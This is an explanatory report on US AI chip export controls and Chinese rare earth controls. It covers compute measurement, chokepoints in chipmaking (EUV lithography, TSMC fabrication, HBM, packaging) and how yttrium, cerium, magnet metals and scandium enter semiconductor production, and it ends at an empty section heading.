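# Rare earth export controls, the chip supply chain and AI safety

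## AI chips, rare earths and export controls

The United States and China each restrict the sale of goods that the other needs to develop artificial intelligence. The American rules, or chip controls, cover AI chips, the fast memory that goes into them and the machines that make both. The Chinese rules, or mineral controls, cover rare earths, several other minerals and the technology for processing them. Makers of chips, chipmaking machines and data-centre equipment use these minerals in small amounts but cannot easily replace them. Both sets of rules matter to AI because producing a model takes an enormous quantity of machinery, which has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. The finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy.

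### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. To train a model, a developer runs it on a vast body of text and other data, and after each batch adjusts the model's internal numbers, which number in the billions or more, to reduce its errors. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it can be measured by counting operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and training, publishes a tally called *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. It lists about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the training time, and marks it as imprecise.

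Training on this scale takes many chips because a single chip is too slow. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022, performs at most 989.4 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training small language models. At that speed, one H100 would take about 670 years to train GPT-4 and nearly 15,000 years to train Grok 3. Developers want to finish in months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's actual training time at 90 to 100 days. Training Grok 3 in 100 days would take about 54,000 H100s running at full speed.

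Chips in a large cluster never reach full speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and the waiting grows with the size of the cluster. *It's All Training* assumes that its own runs got 20% of the rated speed. Matching the output of the 54,000 chips at full speed would take 270,000 chips at 20%, or 135,000 at 40%. Companies have disclosed clusters of the same order of magnitude. xAI used 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) for the part of Grok 4's training in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more to come. Clusters this large can outgrow a single building. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a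 network that will join tens of thousands of GPUs across several data-centre buildings into one cluster with a capacity of one gigawatt.

Since developers own and rent a mixture of chips, a plain count of chips means little. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) sets out the conversion:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit speed of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit speed of an H100}}$$

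The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number; shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length. All these figures are based on rated speeds and leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ a good deal in how much work they do.

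A final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100e available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2024 the share for research and training was higher, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than final runs. A developer that is short of chips can therefore train a smaller model, try fewer ideas or serve fewer customers. What counts as a large amount of compute also changes quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Lee calculated that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

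### What an AI chip consists of

GPUs were originally designed to draw computer graphics. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that they suit AI because its core work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The individual products in a matrix multiplication do not depend on one another, so thousands of simple circuits can compute them at the same time. An ordinary processor has fewer, more versatile circuits. Since 2017, Nvidia has also added units to its GPUs that are only for matrix multiplication. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one cycle of the chip's clock.

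The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished device that contains several dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the calculating. It cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, because the machines that print its circuits can expose only a limited area at a time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, stores data and sends it to the logic die through thousands of fine wires. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and the whole assembly is called a package. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, which joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

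An AI chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its logic, because arithmetic circuits sit idle when they have no data to work on. Memory has improved more slowly than calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A company with excellent logic dies but no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cannot make a competitive AI chip, which is why the United States controls HBM separately.

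Chipmaking starts with quartz, which smelters heat with carbon to free the silicon. Chemical plants purify the silicon to about one foreign atom in a billion, and wafer makers grow it into a single crystal and saw the crystal into discs 30 centimetres across. A foundry, which for the best AI chips is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, then builds the circuits layer by layer. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern in, add new material and polish the surface flat, repeating these steps for months. Meanwhile, one of three memory makers, two South Korean and one American, produces the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, discards the faulty dies and mounts the good ones beside the memory. Other firms fit the finished chips into servers with power supplies and cooling, and a data-centre operator wires thousands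 of servers together. Rare earths are used mostly in the supplies and equipment for these steps, such as polishing powders and the magnets in machinery.

### Rare earths and other critical minerals

The rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides, which fill one row of the periodic table from lanthanum to lutetium. "Earth" is an old chemists' word for an oxide, and "rare" is misleading. Cerium makes up about 60 parts per million of the Earth's crust, which puts it 25th among the 78 common elements, according to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information*. Thulium and lutetium, at about half a part per million, are still more than a hundred times as abundant as gold. Promethium, which is radioactive and decays, is rare and hardly traded. Rich deposits are uncommon. Even a high-grade one usually contains less than 10% rare earths by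 weight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) explains, and the minerals tend to hold several of the metals in one crystal, sometimes with thorium or uranium.

Separating the rare earths is the hard part, because their outermost electrons, which determine how an atom reacts chemically, are much alike. The lanthanides differ mainly in their inner f-electrons, which Science News' *How rare earth elements' hidden properties make modern technology possible* identifies as the source of their magnetism and of the precise colours of light they emit. Neodymium therefore has valuable properties that praseodymium does not quite share, but the two react almost identically with acids and solvents. Separation plants dissolve the mixture, stir it with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour, draw the liquid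 off and repeat, often hundreds of times, until each metal is pure enough to sell.

Magnets are the main use of rare earths by value. To make them, producers crush and concentrate the ore, separate it into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metal and mix the metal into alloys. China's share is larger at the later stages. In 2024 it mined 60% and refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, and made 94% of the permanent magnets of the main industrial type, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia reduced China's refining share to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

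A country that mines rare earth ore may still have to import the refined metal. The United States was the second-largest producer of rare earth ore in 2025, with 51,000 tonnes against China's 270,000, measured as oxide, but it relied on imports for 67% of its consumption of most rare earths, the Congressional Research Service reports. Under current plans, the IEA expects refining capacity outside China in 2035 to handle only about two-thirds of what the new mines there will produce, and magnet factories only a third. Separation plants need specialised equipment and practical know-how, and few suppliers outside China have either.

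Gallium and germanium are not rare earths, though press reports often call them that. One example is Tom's Hardware's *Chinese mineral restrictions spur Australia to scavenge waste*, an article about recovering these two elements. The distinction matters because their supply works differently. Gallium occurs in aluminium and zinc ores, and germanium in zinc ores, according to the *Critical minerals by-products factsheet* (2024) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Producers obtain both only as by-products of other metals, so finding new deposits does not secure the supply. USGS's *Life Cycles of Byproduct Critical Minerals* makes this point about by-product elements in general. A new rare earth separation plant would yield no gallium. Increasing the supply instead requires persuading an aluminium refinery to install recovery equipment for a product that adds little to its income.

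All of these are called critical minerals, meaning that a government considers them essential to its economy or security and their supply at risk. Each government draws up its own list. The US list includes every rare earth except promethium, as well as gallium, germanium, antimony and tungsten.

### Export controls

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods abroad without a government permit, called an export licence. Officials list the controlled goods and define them by technical properties, such as a chip's rated speed or a mineral's chemical form. USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) records that China's rare earth controls of April 2025 name metals, oxides, alloys and compounds. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the controls by shipping an oxide instead of the metal. Controls can also cover knowledge. China, for example, bans the export of technology for processing rare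 earths. Many governments also list companies and institutes that may not receive certain goods without a licence, even where other customers in the same country could.

The effect of a control also depends on how officials treat licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse, and the applicant has to persuade them to make an exception. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The same entry on a control list can therefore amount to a formality or a ban, and a government can move from one to the other without changing the list. Even a licence that officials always grant takes time to obtain, and they learn from the application who is buying and what for.

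The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these export controls in the United States. It writes the detailed regulations, maintains the lists of controlled goods and restricted buyers, decides on licence applications with other departments, and investigates violations. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announces controls and issues licences, while the customs service checks shipments at the border. MOFCOM also handles broader trade policy, including negotiations with the United States. A Chinese refiner that wants to sell dysprosium oxide to a magnet factory in Germany applies to MOFCOM and states who will use the material and how, while an American company that wants to sell a controlled AI chip to a cloud provider in Shanghai applies to BIS.

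Neither agency can do much to restrict a product that the customer can buy elsewhere. Export controls are effective at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government can block it. The United States and its allies control several chokepoints in chipmaking, and China controls the separation of rare earths.

Controls on materials and chips can make people safer by slowing AI only if several conditions hold. The licence rules must reduce what the targeted country obtains, even after smuggling, stockpiles, domestic production and renting computers abroad. The loss of goods must leave that country with less compute, and having less compute must slow its AI development. Slower progress there must then leave people less exposed to the dangers of AI, even though developers in the other country carry on.

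## Why so few firms can make frontier AI chips

### Chokepoints and market share

A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint for a government if three conditions hold. Nobody can make the product without that step. Companies that the government can command, directly or through its allies, do nearly all of the work. And a buyer who loses access would need longer to build a replacement than its stocks would last. Market share measures only how much of the work those companies do. A company could make 90% of the world's server racks and give its government no hold over AI, because any metalworking firm could copy a rack within weeks. A memory maker with a fifth of the market can matter far more if its competitors are sold out and a new factory takes three years. The damage depends on time:

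$$\text{output lost} \approx \text{monthly output that needs the step} \times (\text{months to replace it} - \text{months of stock})$$

AI chips have an unusually narrow supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared it with the trade in goods that have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses. Each such good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. These steps differ a good deal in how long it would take to replace a manufacturer.

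### Design

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips, 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. On the same measure, Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. Such figures are estimates, because the companies rarely disclose unit sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a similar database, the top of most estimated ranges is about twice the bottom.

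Nvidia's share is large, but its rivals can grow quickly. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, shipped 2 million H100e of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Nvidia's best protection is its software. Programmers have used and refined CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing GPU programs, for more than fifteen years, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Moving to another company's chip means rewriting and retesting code, which is expensive but does not require a new factory.

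Nvidia's market share therefore matters less for export controls than the nationality of its competitors. Google, AMD and Amazon are also American, so BIS can restrict them as well as Nvidia. All four companies depend on the same few manufacturers.

### EUV machines

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual approximation is

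$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor $k_1$ depends on the chipmaker's technique. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a realistic value. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

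A chipmaker without EUV can still print lines finer than 43 nanometres by exposing the wafer repeatedly. It divides a dense pattern into several sparser ones, prints and etches the first, and then prints the next in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines. But every extra round needs its own mask, etching and cleaning, and has to line up with the previous round to within a few nanometres. DUV therefore gets steadily worse for mass production as features shrink, rather than failing at a particular size. Epoch AI expects chipmakers that push this method further to face slower production, higher costs and more risk of failure.

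EUV light is hard to produce and direct. A laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. ASML and suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, took about two decades to get from early research to machines that factories could rely on. A competitor would have to reproduce the suppliers' skills as well as ASML's. Epoch AI thinks China's own efforts will probably not deliver machines until after 2030. Judged by how long a replacement would take, EUV machines are the strongest chokepoint in the supply chain.

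The supply of EUV machines also limits everyone's chip production, though the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects it to become the main limit on AI chips only from 2028. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Patel estimates that supplying one gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so 70 new machines could support about 20 gigawatts if they made nothing else. These figures are rough and second-hand.

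### Fabrication and yield

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at the most advanced nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Names such as "3 nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now only labels. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, so the machines alone cannot explain TSMC's position. Yield, the fraction of dies on a wafer that work, explains much of it.

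A speck of dust or a badly etched wire can ruin a die. If such defects fall at random over the wafer, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area $A$ has none is

$$Y = e^{-A D}$$

Suppose a factory averages 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a 90% chance of being free of defects, but an AI die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose, has only a 45% chance. If a second factory has three times as many defects, its yield falls to 74% for phone processors, which is still commercially viable, but to 9% for the large AI dies. A foundry can therefore compete reasonably well in phone chips and still be unable to compete in AI chips.

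Designers can reduce the loss by putting spare blocks on a die. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so a defect in a spare block does no harm. They can also replace one large die with several smaller ones, which have higher yields. In the first factory above, a die of 4 square centimetres has a yield of 67%. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from dies of about 665 square millimetres to dies of about 400 when it came to rely more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's reported yields at 7 nm are below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman, although yields also vary with the design.

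Foundries lower their defect rates by processing huge numbers of wafers and tracing the causes of defects, which favours the foundries that already have the most customers. Customers also can't easily switch, because engineers fit each design to one foundry's process. Moving it to another means redoing much of the physical layout and testing the design again. Samsung or Intel could take over some of TSMC's work, but they would need years to take over most of it.

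### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in leading AI chips. They start with ordinary memory dies, grind them very thin, etch thousands of vertical holes through each, fill the holes with metal and bond the dies into a stack. Small error rates compound as dies are added. If each die in a stack of twelve has a 99% chance of being stacked correctly, about 89% of stacks work, but at 95% per die only about 54% do. A newcomer needs both a modern memory process and very reliable stacking, and must then convince an AI chip designer that its stacks will keep working for years in the heat beside a processor.

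HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spend on components. Their total spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Its share rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. One reason is that each chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the earlier H200.

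### Advanced packaging

TSMC also dominates the step that joins logic and memory. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), connects them through an interposer, which can hold more wires than an ordinary circuit board. Mistakes at this step are costly because a failed package can ruin several good dies and stacks of HBM.

Packaging capacity has nevertheless grown faster than anything else in the chain. TSMC does not publish figures, so the numbers below come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI collected the estimates up to 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives figures for 2026 and 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

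| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Packages are growing too. According to Epoch AI, the largest that TSMC plans to offer will go from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. That is a 2.5-fold increase, while the number of wafers only doubles. If every customer moved to the largest size, TSMC would make fewer packages than before, though each would contain far more silicon.

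Chen reports that equipment for a packaging line takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Intel offers a rival packaging method called EMIB, and other packaging companies are expanding. Packaging can therefore delay the industry for a year or two, but it is a much weaker chokepoint than EUV.

### What limits world output in late 2026

The main bottleneck has changed several times. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and then memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four big American designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A designer that needed more logic wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging.

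Memory is still the most likely limit on chip production at the end of 2026. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda) cites TrendForce estimates that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by its end. It argues that the allocation of HBM now determines how many chips get made. Micron expects the memory shortage to worsen through 2028 and has already committed most of next year's supply (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, said that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but prices support their forecasts. Revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM as well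 as in phones and computers, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*). The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

Demand for HBM hurts buyers of ordinary electronics because it leaves less factory capacity for other memory. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard memory. In December 2026 the market research firm IDC forecast that about two-thirds of phones priced under $200 would disappear by 2027 (Amir, 2026, *Bad news for hardware buyers*). New memory factories would help, but they take years to build, and Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the industry may end up with too many.

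More memory alone would not raise output for long. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of packaging and of 3 nm and 2 nm capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Broadcom has also run short of optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers would have data centres ready for them (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

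When HBM is scarce, chip export controls move compute from one country to another but do little to reduce the world total, because a stack that cannot be sold to China goes to another buyer. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI found that by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly the whole supply.

### If Taiwan's output stopped

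Most of TSMC's advanced factories and nearly all of its CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. An earthquake might stop them for days or weeks, and a war could destroy them. A blockade could stop them for as long as it lasted, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and the factories need constant power and regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts.

Chips already in production would reduce the impact in the first months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Finished chips would therefore keep coming for about four months if only fabrication stopped, or about two if packaging stopped as well. South Korean factories could keep making HBM, but there would be no logic dies to package with most of it.

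Existing data centres outside Taiwan would keep running, so the world would keep the compute it already had but lose growth. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If all AI chip production stopped, then after six months the world would have about 55% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after a year about 30%. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because a few factories outside Taiwan would keep producing. It would also fall more heavily on American developers, who buy most of TSMC's AI chips, than on Huawei, which now relies largely on SMIC.

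Replacing destroyed chip factories would take years. A leading-edge factory typically takes two to three years to build and equip, and longer to reach good yields. If the factories lost 150 EUV machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for more than two years at the current rate of about 70 machines a year.

New factories abroad are slowly reducing the risk. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, and the company plans to start 3 nm production at a second plant there in 2027. In 2022 TSMC said the two plants would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025. The four big AI designers' 12% share comes to about 400,000 wafers, which the two Arizona plants could in principle have supplied at full capacity.

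But by the time both are running, AI will need much more. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better chips provide part of that growth, but the number of wafers is rising too. Apple and other customers also want Arizona's wafers, and the wafers are of little use until they are packaged. AsiaAI.FYI advises chip buyers to watch how much of the Arizona output American plants can package and how much still has to go to Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open a plant in Arizona in 2028.

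Most of the other new factories do not make this kind of chip. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in 2024 and uses older processes suited to cars and industrial equipment. The plant it is building in Dresden, due in 2027 with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month, will also use older processes. Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027 but has never run a factory at scale. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond once all the plants planned there were complete. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan.

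## What rare earths and other minerals do in chipmaking

A finished AI chip contains very little of any rare earth. Chip factories, or fabs, use the metals mainly in their machines and supplies, so a shortage would reduce output indirectly, for example by letting dust onto the wafers or delaying a new lithography machine. How soon output fell would depend on whether the material wears out in use, like a coating, or lasts as long as the machine, like a magnet.

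### Yttrium coatings in etching machines

Etching cuts the circuit pattern into the wafer. The machine lets a gas containing fluorine or chlorine into a vacuum chamber and turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which reacts with the exposed material and removes it. The plasma also erodes the chamber. 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, that fine particles then come off the worn parts, land on the wafer and ruin chips. Toolmakers reduce the problem by coating exposed parts with yttrium oxide or a similar compound. Fluorine turns silicon into a gas that the pumps remove, but it turns the surface of an yttrium coating into a solid that stays in place.

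Without yttrium, a fab could return to aluminium oxide coatings, which wear faster and shed more particles. Its machines would keep running, but more of its chips would fail. If the poorer coatings doubled the defects in the earlier yield example, the share of large AI dies without a defect would fall from 45% to 20%, while the share for phone processors would fall only from 90% to 82%.

Mines produced ore containing 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide in 2025, according to *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual mineral summaries. Most of it came from China and a good deal from Burma. Refining is even more concentrated. 王 cites an estimate by the consultancy CRU that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, including yttrium. The United States has no fully commercial plant that can separate them. American companies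 also buy yttrium from Germany and Austria, but nearly all of it is made from concentrate processed in China. Johnston describes recycling as insignificant and the available substitutes as generally much less effective.

In the eight months after China began requiring export licences for yttrium in April 2025, it sent 17 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States, down from 333 tonnes in the previous eight months, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times in February 2026. Total American imports fell by less, from 457 tonnes in 2024 to 300 tonnes in 2025, Johnston estimates, though the 2025 figure includes three months without controls. Deliveries have been erratic since then. China sent about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, nothing in May or June, and some in July, 王 reports.

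Yttrium prices rose much faster outside China than inside it. In November 2025, Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported for Reuters that yttrium oxide cost $270 a kilogram in Europe, 45 times as much as in January, and around $7 in China. By February 2026 the price had risen another 60%, to about 69 times its level a year earlier. In November 2026 it reached about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe, while Chinese buyers paid $9. The head of Aclara, a rare earth mining company, told Bloomberg that the yttrium traded outside China may well be stock that left the country before the controls. If so, buyers outside China are competing for a shrinking supply.

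Japan has lost more of its yttrium supply than any other large buyer. It imported 204 tonnes of yttrium in the first half of 2026, 74% less than in the first half of 2024, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), which cites Nikkei. Japanese companies bought from twelve countries and regions besides China but could not make up the difference. Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026.

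Coating manufacturers suffered first. Two North American firms told Reuters they had paused production for lack of yttrium. One turned away smaller customers to keep material for large ones, including makers of jet engines, which need yttrium for heat-resistant coatings. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to process Chinese yttrium in Fukuoka into coating material for chipmaking machines and sell some of it back to China, but by August it had none to spare for export.

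Chinese companies may take over this work. 王 notes that some finished coating powders can leave China without the licence required for yttrium oxide, and several Chinese firms are developing powders and coated parts for etching machines. A foreign toolmaker that cannot get the oxide may therefore still be able to buy a Chinese powder, if its customers accept it. That makes a complete stoppage less likely, but it moves another manufacturing step into China.

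### Cerium for polishing, neodymium and dysprosium for magnets

Chipmakers polish the wafer flat many times as they build up its layers, because a bump would put the next pattern out of focus. For some of these steps they use a slurry of cerium oxide particles. Cerium oxide bonds briefly with the silicon oxide on the wafer and pulls it away, so the polishing is fast but nearly stops when it reaches silicon nitride underneath. Silica slurries also work, but they are slower or less selective. A fab that changed slurry would also have to readjust the process and check its yield again.

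Cerium is one of the safer rare earths to depend on. TrendForce's *China's Toughest Rare-Earth Rules Hit Global Chip Supply* (2025) reports that equipment makers said it would be hard to replace if China restricted it, but China's controls on individual rare earths have not included it. Cerium is also plentiful. Although China mined 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025, the American mine at Mountain Pass works an ore rich in cerium. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) gives an average price of $1.71 a kilogram for cerium oxide, compared with $73 for neodymium oxide.

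Neodymium goes into the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium keeps them from losing their magnetism when they get hot. In a lithography machine, motors containing these magnets move the stage, the platform that carries the wafer. The stage has to start, stop and reverse within a fraction of a second and still position the wafer to within a few nanometres, so the motors hold and push it without contact. Ferrite magnets are far too weak for a stage this fast. Samarium-cobalt magnets come closer to the strength needed, but China restricts samarium as well.

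Magnets last for decades, so a shortage would delay new lithography machines but leave existing ones running. The quantities needed are also small. Even if every EUV machine contained half a tonne of magnets, which is a high estimate, ASML would need 35 tonnes a year to build about 70 machines. The US government considered buying 450 tonnes of magnet blocks for its stockpile in 2025 alone. The difficulty is getting magnets of the right shape and grade from an approved supplier. China makes 94% of the main industrial type, and a Japanese official quoted by Keen and Georges (2026) put Japan's share of advanced magnets and alloys at about 15%.

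Japanese magnet makers are short of dysprosium too. Japan imported 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the first half of 2024, and none in four of the six months. TrendForce reports that Proterial, a large magnet maker, received no new export licences between November 2025 and July 2026.

Hard drives also need these magnets, in the motor that spins the discs and in the arm that moves the reading head. Data centres use hard drives to store large amounts of data cheaply. A shortage would push data centres towards flash memory, which costs more and is also in short supply, but it would not reduce the number of AI chips.

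### Scandium and sputtering targets

Sputtering is a way of laying down very thin films. Inside a vacuum chamber, ions strike a slab of metal, called a target, and knock off atoms that settle on the wafer. Manufacturers use sputtering to put scandium into radio chips. The filters that separate one radio band from another contain a thin film of aluminium nitride, which vibrates when voltage is applied to it. Adding scandium makes the film respond more strongly, so the filter can handle the wide bands of 5G networks. Without scandium, manufacturers would have to return to plain aluminium nitride, which makes worse filters.

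Chip analyst Dylan Patel told Reuters in February 2026 that American chipmakers were running low on scandium, with months rather than years of stock left and no working source outside China. American officials and people in the industry also described delays in Chinese licences, and one official thought China was targeting the chip industry in particular. Patel's claim about sources is too strong, at least for scandium oxide. *Scandium* (Johnston 2026) reports that 89% of American imports between 2021 and 2024 came from Japan, which refined them from Philippine material, and 11% came from China. Patel may be right about high-purity metal or finished targets, for which there is less data.

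World output of scandium oxide is only about 80 tonnes a year, with China the largest producer, and nobody recycles it. The United States imported about 4 tonnes in 2025. A market this small is easy to disrupt, but a single new plant could also supply much of it. The radio filters that use scandium are not part of an AI chip, so even a severe shortage would affect phones and base stations long before data centres.

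Limits on the supply of targets containing rare earths could also affect memory. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that Samsung had bought target materials from China for a flash memory chip with about 300 layers. It also cited a forecast that new Chinese rules would delay another Samsung flash product by three to six months. China suspended those rules a month later. Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, is different from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that limits AI chip production.

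### Gallium, germanium and tungsten

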